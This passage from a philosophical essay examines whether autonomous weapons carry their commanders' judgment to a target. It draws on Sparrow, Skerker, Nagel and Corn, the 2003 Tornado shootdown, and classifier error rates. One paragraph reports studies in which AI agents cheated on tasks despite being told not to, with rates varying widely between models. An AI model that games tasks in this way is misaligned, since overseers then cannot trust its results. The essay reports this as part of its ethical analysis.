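But Sparrow notes that this treats the robot as the killer, which he finds problematic unless the machine is a moral agent. A "killer robot" might just be a tool that one person uses to try to kill another. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer who releases the weapon and whoever it kills, even if the officer cannot identify them. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away is in much the same position.

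Advocates of autonomous weapons praise them for making complex decisions without human input. Sparrow thinks that the more they do this, the harder it is to believe that they are mere tools. A machine without full moral agency might still have enough agency, or imitate it well enough, to cast doubt on what he calls the "transmission" of intention. But he concedes that at least some of the weapons in development will probably have no agency at all, and that these arguably count as "transmitting the intentions of those who command their use".

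This is a notable concession from a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, and it gives defenders their third premise for many weapons. It doesn't give them the other three, because the intention may be only general and involve no judgment about the people who turn out to fit the description.

Sparrow then uses the concession to support his own case. Defenders had argued that a Hellfire missile does the same damage whether a helicopter crew, a remote pilot or a robot fires it, so the robot makes no difference to the victim. Sparrow replies that if the robot is the means of killing, then the commander's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile. He argues that killing someone with it may be disrespectful, in the way that mutilating an enemy's corpse is disrespectful although it causes no further suffering. In a reply to *Robots and respect*, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves called this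 supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. The dispute is about what a way of killing expresses, and either side could be right whether or not the weapon chooses anything.

### How much the people left open

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets without human oversight and, more unusually, is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. He adds the second condition to exclude simpler machines, such as the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and to pick out weapons whose behaviour people struggle to explain without talking as if the weapon had reasons.

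Uncertainty does not make a machine an agent, any more than it makes a roulette wheel one. But it shows how much people left undecided when they launched the machine, which seems to be what interests Sparrow most in the 2026 interview. In the summer of that year, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine, and *The New York Times* reported that it was fully autonomous. According to Sparrow, the drone recognised the propane tanks at petrol stations and tried to crash into them. He doubts that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen gas cylinders as the target, pointed the drone at a particular station and decided to fire.

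He tells Jacobin that it is also hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine. It can distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor, and some models count vehicles so that the column is well inside the minefield before the first explosion. He puts the Terminator, or something like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets, at the far end of his scale. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited* moves from autonomous weapon systems to what its subtitle calls "autonomous military operations". The change of scale could matter a good deal for the third premise, because software that ran a whole operation might choose the box as well as the radar inside it.

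On this scale, the more a weapon's users have already settled, the less choice the weapon adds. This is a sensible way to read the premise, but it has an uncomfortable consequence. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier in which a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that when his side launches such drones, "we know everything will be dead" in the area they have selected.

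If the drones kill everything in the area, they have very little left to choose. The people who chose the area also chose its occupants as targets, just as people who order an artillery barrage do. A weapon can therefore meet the third premise by being indiscriminate. The more selectively a weapon attacks the people in an area, the less clear it is who selected the targets.

### A right that soldiers cede only to each other

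Jenkins and Purves, who had rejected Sparrow's distinction between autonomous and ordinary weapons, later proposed another with Michael Skerker. Skerker and colleagues begin with the moral equality of combatants, the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to kill one another and equally liable to be killed. They ask where that permission comes from, because killing a person normally violates a right.

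They answer that volunteers, by becoming soldiers, cede to enemy soldiers their right not to be targeted, provided those enemies follow the rules and serve states that are basically just. The enemy soldiers do the same in return. Nobody has to say this, since it comes with the role. Soldiers do not give up the right altogether, because a civilian who shoots a rule-abiding soldier still wrongs that soldier.

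Skerker and colleagues next argue that one can cede such a right only to a being that can bear duties. The holder of a permission may choose not to use it, so the holder must be able to tell when not to. A landlord entitled to evict a tenant, for example, can decide to wait because the tenant is seriously ill. In their view, this judgment requires responding to moral reasons and having some interests of one's own. An autonomous weapon can follow a moral rule, but it cannot grasp how that rule differs from one about matching shirts and ties. It has no life that matters to it, so it cannot appreciate that people's lives matter to them. Skerker and colleagues rank it below a sociopath in this respect, because a sociopath at least values his own life.

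A commander cannot pass the permission on, either. A client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not allowed the accountant to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Likewise, the radar crew has given the enemy commander permission to attack them, but has not given the munition permission and could not do so. A crew member who survives an attack by a pilot who followed the rules has no grounds to resent the pilot, but one who survives an attack by an autonomous weapon could rationally resent the officer who launched it.

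A defender will answer that the commander holds the permission and uses it, and that the munition plays the same role as a gun. Skerker and colleagues accept this reasoning for guns, which do not target anybody, and for the missile officer on a submarine, who makes a targeting decision and can feel its weight however far away the target is. But an autonomous weapon targets people on its own. They say that its "intermediate status" makes it impossible for the commander to count as having targeted the people it attacks, which amounts to denying the third premise.

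The argument applies only to volunteers, and many radar crews are conscripts. It also assumes the moral equality of combatants, which revisionist just war theorists reject. If soldiers instead lose their right by fighting for an unjust cause, they have not ceded it to anyone, and it is less clear why their killer would have to be a duty-bearer. Skerker and colleagues want to explain why so many people find killing by robot grotesque, and they admit that they are not trying to convert revisionists. They also disclose that one of the three finds such a death no worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

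### Whether the in-between status survives the dilemma

A referee used a version of Robillard's dilemma to argue that the objection fails whether the weapon is crude or sophisticated. If the weapon is too crude to follow the moral rules of war, it is not an agent, and the person who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must meet the requirements for moral agency, and soldiers could then cede their rights to it.

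Skerker and colleagues grant the point about unsophisticated weapons, including the Harpy and our radar hunter, neither of which can recognise a school or a surrender. The commander who launches one of these counts as targeting the crew it kills, and the argument from ceded rights gives no reason to object. Sparrow, Robillard and these critics roughly agree about the simplest autonomous weapons.

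Their defence concerns the sophisticated weapons. A future weapon might follow the rules as well as a soldier does because it gets fewer facts wrong and shoots more accurately, even if it lacks some of the capacities that moral agency requires. Good conduct therefore doesn't prove moral agency. This convincingly answers the second half of the referee's dilemma, but Robillard could accept all of it. He would say that the sophisticated weapon is not an agent, so its decisions belong to the people who built and launched it.

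The critics still need to explain why a sophisticated non-agent interferes with the commander's targeting when a crude one does not. If targeting means picking something out with sensors, crude weapons such as the Harpy do it too, and the critics should not have conceded that those weapons don't interfere. If it means deciding for reasons, sophisticated weapons can't do it either, on the critics' own account of what machines lack.

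Suppose engineers improve the munition so that it holds its fire when it recognises children or raised hands. The same commander launches it against the same radar crew, who are not surrendering, and it strikes them at the same moment as the cruder model would have. According to this argument, the strike violates the crew's rights, although a strike with the cruder model would not have. It is hard to believe that a weapon wrongs the people it kills because it would have spared others.

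Critics could reply that the improved weapon does more of the work a soldier would have done, and that at some point the commander does too little of it to count as the one who targets. This may be the best defense of the in-between status, but it makes that status depend on how much the commander left undecided, as on Sparrow's scale. A commander who sends a very sophisticated weapon after one known radar at a known site has left almost nothing undecided, and it would be strange to say that the software had taken over.

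Skerker and colleagues also reply in a footnote to Robillard, who holds that an autonomous weapon merely acts on conditional orders that people programmed into it. They leave open whether machine learning could produce decisions that go beyond such orders. They object that soldiers stand in a reciprocal relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. If the relationship included designers, an enemy could permissibly attack an elderly retired engineer for having helped design an aircraft thirty years earlier.

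The point about the engineer is surely right, but it doesn't apply to the commander, who is a combatant. On the same theory, combatants are the people to whom the radar crew has ceded its right. The point does raise some difficulty for a defender who traces the choice between the bridge and the hill back to whoever wrote the ranking, since that person may be a civilian with no permission to target anybody. The defender would have to say that the commander adopts the ranking by launching the munition. This seems fair if the commander knows roughly what the ranking contains, but a commander who has never heard of it adopts it only in the sense that people accept terms and conditions they haven't read.

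### Orders to soldiers

A commander who sends a helicopter crew to attack the radars also acts through others, and the crew are clearly agents. If orders to soldiers transmit the commander's judgment, it might seem fussy to deny that a munition transmits it too.

The law requires soldiers to use their own judgment even when they follow orders, at least about obvious crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime can plead superior orders only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

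On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police imposed a curfew on Arab villages near the border with Jordan, with orders to shoot anyone outdoors after five in the evening. Much like an autonomous weapon's mission parameters, the order specified an area, a period and a description of the target. Many villagers were away at work and had not heard about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, the police killed nearly fifty people as they came home, including women and children. In other villages, officers under the same order let returning workers through. The military court that convicted several of the Kafr Qasim police held that soldiers must refuse an order whose unlawfulness hangs over it like a black flag.

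The workers in those other villages survived because the officers did not carry out the order as given. A weapon set with the same area, hours and target profile would have fired in every village.

Subordinates also interpret orders. Many armies train officers to state the purpose of a mission and leave some of the means to the people carrying it out. A crew that finds the radar on a school roof, and knows the purpose is to protect the helicopters, can ask whether jamming the signal would be enough. The commander can keep the order short because the crew will work out what it leaves unsaid. Nobody does this for a munition after the commander enters its settings, so they need to contain much more than the order did.

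Some engineers hope to give weapons the ability to refuse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a weapon within ethical limits. Sparrow objects in *Robots and respect* that this treats ethics as a tidy set of ranked rules. Even if the governor worked, Robillard's argument would apply to it. Its refusals would be further conditional orders that people had written in advance. They would carry more of the designers' judgment to the target, which could save lives, but they would not be a second judgment of the kind the officers near Kafr Qasim made.

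Such software would also be limited in its ability to copy mercy. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people can feel mercy and choose not to kill even when killing would be permissible. A rule against unlawful attacks would not produce this restraint, because the attack that the merciful soldier declines is lawful.

A weapon could also report back and wait for instructions. Sparrow has two doubts about this. First, a weapon that has to call its operator loses much of its military value, because armies want autonomous weapons for places where the enemy jams communications and for fights that are too fast for people. Second, recognising a hard moral case takes as much moral understanding as resolving it, so if we can't trust a machine to resolve such cases, we can't trust it to know when to ask for instructions.

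Sparrow's second doubt is too strong. A weapon doesn't need to recognise hard cases if it refers to its operator everything outside a very narrow class of easy ones, such as lone radars in open desert. It would refer many cases that weren't hard, but the operator could deal with those. It would still miss a hard case that looked easy to its sensors. The first doubt is harder to answer, because the weapon has to contact the operator more often as the class of easy cases narrows.

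The second judgment is not always a good one. Ramos (2026) opens his case for human judgment, *We Shot the Wrong People*, with his own Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. As the title indicates, soldiers with every human capacity also kill people they should not. Suppose the munition makes fifty strikes and five are wrong. A crew on the same mission might call off three of those five but also fire in anger at four targets their order did not cover. They would then have made six wrongful strikes, one more than the machine.

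The third premise is thus truer of the munition than of the crew. Soldiers add choices of their own, so a platoon can depart from its commander's judgment, for better or worse. Critics who prefer the soldier must value having a second person who can disagree with the commander, rather than faithful transmission. Defenders of the weapon have to argue that one judgment, made before launch, can be enough.

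Armies do sometimes proceed on that basis. A gun crew firing at coordinates 20 km away cannot see the target and has little information on which to base an objection. But a forward observer may be watching the target for the crew, while the commander of the radar hunt has no such observer.

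## What designers decide and what reaches the weapon

A forward observer can warn a gun crew that a bus has stopped beside the target. An autonomous weapon can rely only on its sensors and on how its designers prepared it to respond to their readings. If it spares the bus, much of the credit goes to those designers, who finished their work long before the attack. Robillard thinks that the designers and the people who launched the weapon really made whatever decisions it carries out.

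In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. One of his examples was a checkers program. People chose the factors it considered, such as the value of pieces gained or lost, and the program adjusted the weight of each factor by going over the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener warned that this kind of programming keeps designers and operators from really understanding many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

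Designers decide more or less of a weapon's behaviour depending on how they build it. They can write thresholds by hand, train a classifier on labelled images, or give a general model instructions in ordinary language. One weapon may combine all three methods.

### Thresholds written by hand

An engineer who sets a weapon's thresholds chooses what it measures and where the limits lie, but no one chooses everything that falls within those limits.

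Suppose the enemy's radar normally transmits at 9.1 GHz, but its crew can retune it. So that the munition doesn't miss a retuned radar, an engineer sets it to attack the source of any signal between 9.0 and 9.5 GHz. Many fishing boats carry navigation radars that transmit at about 9.4 GHz, so they also fit the target profile. A real munition would check more than the frequency, but each further check would also let through some things the engineer did not have in mind. The engineer had a good reason for the wide range, and it might do no harm inland, but near a harbour it could kill a fishing crew.

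Broad criteria of this kind contributed to the deaths of two British airmen on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry's findings. An American Patriot air-defence battery shot down their Tornado at 02:48 local time as it returned to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq.

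The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as our munition does, were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria when it began its descent towards the airfield.

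The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent the friend-or-foe signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, in keeping with their rules for self-defence.

The Board concluded that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the airmen did not know about. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

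People decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous weapon attack in the sense used here. (The Board says the battery was operating "autonomously", but it means that the crew were working on their own.) But the crew had little to go on except the computer's classification, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person who decides within a minute, based on one symbol, may do little more than pass on what the programmers decided earlier.

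The Board considered that the criteria programmed into the battery for recognising a missile should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. There is a case for broad criteria, since a battery that fails to recognise an incoming missile may lose its radar and its crew. But whoever approved these criteria was making a judgment about missiles, and nobody judged that an aircraft coming in to land in Kuwait should count as one.

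Defenders can fairly reply that this was a mistake of fact, the kind that better engineering reduces, and that the thresholds were not the only error that night. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The Board's list also includes the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the planning of the aircraft's route. Still, deciding how broad to make the criteria also means deciding how much danger to friendly aircraft is acceptable to protect the battery, which is a moral question. The right answer depends on who else is flying nearby, which a programmer writing criteria for use anywhere in the world could not know.

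### A classifier trained on images

Engineers could let the radar hunter find silent radars too by adding synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. They would then collect images of vehicles, label the ones that show air-defence radars, and train a neural network to tell these from other vehicles.

In this case people choose the training images, their labels, the type of network and the score above which the munition treats an object as a target. Training, rather than any person, determines which features of an image raise that score, by adjusting the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels.

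The features a network uses can come from the ground around a vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested a network on radar images with the vehicles removed. For MSTAR, a standard collection of images of military vehicles, the test blanked out the middle of each image and left only a frame of surrounding ground 16 pixels wide. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, about seven times the rate expected from guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with more vehicle types, it scored 63.3% without the vehicle, which is 25 times chance.

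A network trained on these images can get many of its answers from the background, like the classifier that identified wolves by the snow. The vehicle alone is usually enough: when the researchers supplied only the vehicle, scores were 98.5% on MSTAR and 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR. But training on the labels rewards a correct answer whether it comes from the vehicle or the ground around it.

Accuracy can fall sharply when the ground changes. On ATRNet-STAR, it was 96.8% in the scenes used for training and 22.8% in new ones. One should be careful about applying this result to a weapon, because naming one of many vehicle types is harder than separating radars from everything else, and 22.8% is still about nine times chance. But a manufacturer who tested only on familiar ground could honestly have reported 96.8% to a buyer, and a commander who read that figure would have had no reason to expect the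 drop. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists coping with unseen imaging conditions and new kinds of target among the requirements for such systems.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, makes the more general complaint that military AI has to turn the world into data it can compute, and so cannot take into account anything that nobody can put into numbers. This is certainly true of the grief of a radar operator's family, but less clearly true of schools, which engineers can mark on a map or teach a network to recognise. The vehicle images point to nearly the opposite problem, that a network can use information its designers never wanted it to use.

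### The same classifier in two places

Even if a classifier's error rates in use match those in testing, the most important judgment may remain unmade. Suppose tests show that the munition's classifier flags 95% of air-defence radars and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. The commander could send the munition to a remote plateau or to an area crossed by a main road, each containing ten radars.

| | Remote plateau | Main road |
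|---|---|---|
| Radars | 10 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 100 | 2,000 |
| Radars flagged, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Other vehicles flagged, on average | 1 | 20 |
| Share of flagged objects that are radars | about 90% | about 32% |

With *R* radars and *N* other vehicles, the share is

*0.95R ÷ (0.95R + 0.01N)*.

With ten radars, the share of flagged objects that are radars falls to one half when there are 950 other vehicles. Along the main road, about two out of every three flagged objects are not radars, although the classifier is exactly as good there as on the plateau.

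The designer set the error rates without knowing where the munition would be used. The commander chose the place, and may have heard only that the classifier is "95% accurate", which is easy to mistake for the chance that a flagged object is a radar. As with the schools, each may have left it to the other to consider the danger, and nobody considered the figure of 32%.

The designer also chose the score at which the munition flags an object. Suppose a stricter setting would have flagged only 80% of radars but just 0.1% of other vehicles. On the main road, it would have flagged eight radars and two other vehicles, instead of 9.5 and 20. By choosing the looser setting, the designer adds 1.5 radars and 18 other vehicles to those flagged, or 12 other vehicles for each additional radar. On the plateau, the same choice adds the same 1.5 radars but only 0.9 of another vehicle, or 0.6 for each additional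 radar.

A conscientious designer might accept the trade-off the setting produces on the plateau and be appalled by the one it produces on the main road. But the munition uses the same setting in both places. Because the trade-off depends on the traffic, the setting alone does not show how much its designer thought a bystander's life was worth.

The designer could partly fix this by letting the commander adjust the setting, or by supplying a chart that shows the share of false targets for different amounts of traffic. A commander with a decent estimate of the traffic could then judge the whole risk before launch. This suggests that dividing the work between designers and commanders doesn't always destroy the judgment.

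But the estimate also has to stay good, and so do the error rates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways in which the conditions of use can depart from the training data. Writing *x* for the image and *y* for its correct label:

- In a label shift, the mix of labels *p(y)* changes, but each kind of object looks as it did before. Moving from the plateau to the main road is a label shift.
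- In a covariate shift, the images themselves change, for instance in brightness or contrast. New ground behind the vehicles has a similar effect, and here the 95% and the 1% may no longer hold.
- In a concept shift, the images stay the same but the correct labels change. If the army hands an old radar over to a civilian airport, the right answer changes while the picture does not.

Engineers can have a weapon hold its fire when an image looks too unlike the training images. This would help on unfamiliar ground, but not much on the main road, where the trucks look like those in the training set and there are far more of them. To detect that difference, the weapon would have to count the objects it detects and stop when the mix looks wrong. Neither check would reveal that the radar now belongs to an airport, so somebody has to give the weapon that information or keep it away.

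### Instructions in ordinary language

A written order can express much that a threshold or a set of labelled pictures cannot. Engineers could build a munition around a general model like those behind today's chatbots, and the commander could type an order to destroy the air-defence radars that threaten the helicopters, leave alone any near a school, and stop once the wounded are out. The order includes the commander's purpose, which a box or time limit does not. A good model might apply it sensibly to cases the commander never listed, as a human crew would.

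People write this order, and the model's developers choose its training data and which behaviour to reward. But none of them decides how the model will interpret "near" when the school is 300 metres away behind a hill, or how heavily it will weigh the danger to the helicopters against the school's proximity. The model's answer will depend on vast amounts of text and many rounds of training, none of which dealt with this particular situation.

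Giving orders in language therefore makes it easier for mission parameters to express a commander's judgment, but harder to maintain that the weapon adds no choice of its own. An instruction to attack every signal in a certain range is so simple that it needs no interpretation, but it also leaves out nearly everything the commander cares about. A weapon that follows a more detailed order has to interpret it. This creates a tension for defenders who want the weapon to be a mere tool and also want it to respond to reasons.

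Wiener also worried about wishes that come true in the wrong way. He retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener thought people face a similar danger when they use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to intervene. He wrote that they had better check, before starting it, that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" rather than a colourful imitation.

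Applying this to war, he thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a "push-button war". Designers would have to train such a machine on a war game, because fighting enough real wars of this kind to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. The radar hunter could fail in the same way on a smaller scale. If its designers trained it in a simulator that gave a point for each radar destroyed and contained no schools, nothing in its training would have taught it to avoid schools.

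A clear instruction is not always enough, even though modern models are much less literal than the monkey's paw and most would infer that the man did not want his son dead. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 leading models not to cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The strictest wording, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, the rates at which agents cheated on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (the latter figure as reported by Faisal, 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*), though none of these agents is a weapon.

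The size of that range suggests that developers can do much to make a model follow its instructions. It also means that a commander who types the same order into two models may be launching weapons that behave very differently. The people who build and buy the weapon have to find this out, because the commander can hardly do so in the field.

### Moving the judgment to the people who build and buy

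In *Autonomous weapons systems*, the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn (2016) argues that for most weapons, a legal review before purchase is only a preliminary step, and the judgment of whoever decides when, where and how to use them matters more. For truly autonomous weapons, he expects compliance with the law of war to depend mainly on development and procurement, because commanders will have very little influence over how the weapon behaves once they have launched it.

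He reaches this view by comparing weapons with soldiers, whom he also calls autonomous weapon systems. The law lets soldiers use their own judgment because commanders train and discipline them and set the tone of the unit. An autonomous weapon is more like a replacement who arrives at the front straight from basic training. Even that comparison is too favorable to the weapon, because the new soldier begins to absorb the unit's culture on arrival. The commander must take it "on faith" that the weapon's makers prepared it properly.

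Corn therefore wants armed forces to do more before a weapon reaches the field. He wants them to precisely define its purpose and any limits on its use, set national standards that give more confidence in the weapon than in a trained soldier, and have lawyers who understand the technology review it under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty.

He would also move some of the criminal liability to the officials who approve weapons. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can convict commanders for crimes that they should have known their subordinates would commit. Corn proposes an equivalent "procurement responsibility". The official who approved an autonomous weapon would be criminally liable for its violation of the law of war if the process for vetting it had been objectively inadequate. The threat of prosecution should make officials cautious about what they approve.

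One of Corn's reasons for demanding more of weapons than of soldiers now looks too optimistic. He says people's flaws are often hidden until it is too late, as with Robert Bales, an American sergeant who massacred Afghan villagers in 2012, whereas experts should be able to inspect software objectively and debug it. But a network's reliance on the ground behind a vehicle is also a hidden flaw, and an accuracy of 96.8% on familiar scenes does not reveal it. Corn still has a point, because the researchers found this flaw by erasing the vehicles and testing the network again, which is a kind of experiment nobody can run on a person.

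A more serious objection is that the people who develop and buy a weapon don't judge any particular attack. They approve a type of munition that may fly thousands of missions, in countries and wars they know nothing about. Corn acknowledges a version of this difficulty when he says that procurement officials rarely command anyone, which is why the present doctrine doesn't cover them. He thinks the law can overcome this by asking what failures they could have foreseen. That may be a fair test for blame, but it doesn't show that their judgment reaches an attack they never considered.

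The Tornado shootdown shows how little of an attack an official who approves a weapon might foresee. An official approving the Patriot could have worked out that criteria broad enough to cover any anti-radiation missile might also fit some friendly aircraft. But the official could hardly have known that a battery in Kuwait would still be waiting for its communications equipment on the night a Tornado's friend-or-foe system failed. The people on the spot had to deal with those circumstances, and under Corn's proposal they would still have to use their own judgment.

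Corn's examples also suggest that he moves too much judgment away from commanders. Neither a landmine nor the Phalanx gun can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Yet many states have banned anti-personnel mines, while few people object to the Phalanx. Corn's explanation, like Burri's argument about suitable contexts, depends on where each weapon is used. But someone has to choose that location, and in the radar hunt the commander does. Choosing the main road instead of the plateau lowered the share of real targets from 90% to 32%.

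Armed forces could join the two halves by defining a weapon's use in advance, as he demands. The buyers could approve the munition only for areas with no more than ten other vehicles for each radar, and the commander would have to check the traffic against that limit. If both did their part carefully and the error rates held, people would have judged the risk of the mission as a whole and accepted that about two of every 21 objects the munition flags on the plateau will not be radars.

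That is a moral judgment, and it might be sound. But one of those two objects could be a water truck with a tall folded mast. Neither the buyers nor the commander decided that its driver was a fair target, and any of them would have spared the driver after one look at the truck.

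## Killing people the commander has never seen or picked out

Critics sometimes blame the distance between the killer and the killed, since nobody was there to look at the water truck. They also object that the commander has no particular victim in mind. They tend to make both complaints at once, although either can hold without the other. A sniper can pick out one man from a kilometre away, while a soldier who buries a mine kneels where somebody will die without knowing who it will be.

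### Intending to kill whoever fits

The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. The speaker may have a particular sloop in mind, or any sloop may do. The commander's intention in the radar hunt is general in the second way, because the commander wants to destroy radars but has no particular ones in mind.

Suppose each of the four radars in the box has a crew of three. At 11:20 the munition dives at the radar by the bridge and kills everyone inside, including a corporal who swapped onto that shift at ten o'clock. When the commander launched the munition at 09:00, it was not yet settled that the corporal would die. A commander who orders a strike on a bunker with three people locked inside may not know their names either, but in that case it is already settled whom the strike will kill, and the commander is only ignorant of who they are.

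A general intention is enough to make a killing intentional, even if the victim's identity was not yet settled when the killer acted. A terrorist who leaves a bomb in a market means to kill whoever is there, and we don't excuse him for having nobody particular in mind. In the same way, the commander meant to kill whoever was operating such a radar. The corporal was operating one, so the commander killed him intentionally.

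The commander's general intention to destroy radars doesn't cover the driver of the water truck. The truck matched the target profile, but it wasn't a radar. Such an intention covers the people at the target only when the commander's description is true of them, whatever the sensors report.

Whether a commander's judgment applies to people the commander has never seen depends on what the target description contains. If operating an air-defence radar in wartime makes someone a legitimate target, then a commander's judgment that it does is true of an unknown corporal operating one. Learning the corporal's name and home town would add nothing to the case for the strike. Armies constantly rely on this kind of judgment. Soldiers lying in ambush have orders to fire on enemy troops who come down a track, and they aren't expected to know in advance who will come. But they do see who comes, and can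 let a party of stretcher-bearers pass.

### Nagel's requirement

The best-known argument that such killing is too impersonal comes from Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), which tries to explain why some acts of war are wrong however much good they would do. Nagel argues that hostility is a relation between persons, so it must be justified by something about the person it is directed at. For example, in an argument with a taxi driver over the fare, it is out of place to mock his accent or let down one of his tyres, because neither has anything to do with the quarrel.

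Nagel applies the same principle to killing. If you machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at you, you are, surprisingly, treating him as a human being, because you are responding to the threat he poses. If you machine-gunned his wife and children nearby to distract him, you would be using them as a means. Nagel considers Hiroshima the same crime on a larger scale.

Nagel also gives a more demanding version, though only as a rough statement. Whatever one intentionally does to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should show an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Without this, an attack becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". Nagel tentatively connects the idea with what an attacker could say to the victim. A soldier could say "It's either you or me" to an enemy soldier while bayoneting him, but nobody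 could offer the people of Hiroshima that kind of justification.

The commander could tell the corporal, "Your radar was guiding missiles at the helicopters that were coming for our wounded." That explanation is about what the corporal was doing, and any radar operator would understand it. The commander could tell the truck driver only that the truck looked like a radar. So a general intention seems able to meet Nagel's requirement when the description fits the victim and states what makes the victim a target, but it fails when the description doesn't fit.

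In the same essay, Sparrow worries that nobody stands in the right relationship to a person whom a machine selects. *Robots and respect* adds that this relationship includes granting that the person might have had a right to be left alone. Sparrow concedes that the relationship might still hold between the victim and the officer who launched the weapon, and compares the case to mines, whose victims are not yet determined when soldiers lay the mines. He therefore relies on the conventional account of respect. He argues that making people liable to be killed by robots treats them "like vermin", and that public hostility to the idea suggests most people already see it that way.

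Skerker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that Sparrow may have missed Nagel's point, which concerns the person under attack more than the attacker. On their reading, an attack respects its victims if it targets them for something they chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, rather than for their ethnic group or presence in an area. A sophisticated autonomous weapon could attack on that basis.

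It is right to look at the victim, but Nagel is concerned with the danger the victim poses more than with the victim's choices. He thinks we may kill a "morally pure conscript" who drives a tank towards us full of regret, but not a wicked hairdresser who supports the war, because only the conscript is dangerous. This matters for the radar hunt because many radar operators are conscripts who had no choice, but their radars are just as dangerous to the helicopters.

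Nagel's principle could also rule out much more than autonomous weapons. In another footnote he admits that modern war may be too impersonal and large-scale to be an acceptable form of hostility, in which case his view would amount in practice to pacifism. Anyone who uses the principle to object only to autonomous weapons has to explain why it would permit artillery.

### The comparison with cruise missiles

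Jenkins and Purves make this point when they reject Sparrow's distinction in their response to *Robots and respect*. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and sending autonomous weapons instead would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it.

Skerker and colleagues later identified three features of autonomous attacks: the person who authorises the attack doesn't know who will die, it may not yet be settled who will, and that person has no personal relationship with those killed. Artillery and cruise missile attacks can share all three features, and most people accept those weapons.

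The comparison with shelling works well for the victims' identities. A shell kills whoever is at the crossroads when it lands, including someone who decided to go there while it was in the air. The comparison works less well for the thing attacked and its surroundings.

| | Cruise missile fired at a known radar site | Radar-hunting munition | Anti-vehicle mine on a road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know which people will die? | No | No | No |
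| Is it settled at the start who they will be? | Not if the crew might change | No | No |
| Has anyone picked out the object to be hit? | Yes | No | No |
| Can anyone check what is next to the strike? | Yes | Only by checking the whole box | Yes |

A planner who aims a cruise missile at a radar can study photographs of it, notice a school beside it and cancel the strike. If the planner approves the strike, the missile takes the warhead to the place the planner judged, even from 1,000 km away. This is probably the clearest case of a machine carrying a person's judgment to a target, and it doesn't require anyone to know the radar's crew. Distance matters very little, except that conditions at the target may change during the flight.

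The commander of the radar hunt has approved a description and an area, so he has no specific site to study. Defenders can find closer precedents than the cruise missile. In Vietnam, American guns fired a large share of their shells at trails and crossroads where nobody had seen the enemy, in case the enemy was passing, but people criticised the practice at the time. Anti-personnel mines also kill people nobody has picked out, and many states have banned them. Homing torpedoes have caused much less controversy, perhaps because there are usually few bystanders in the waters where navies use them. The precedents most like a hunt over inhabited land are therefore the least accepted.

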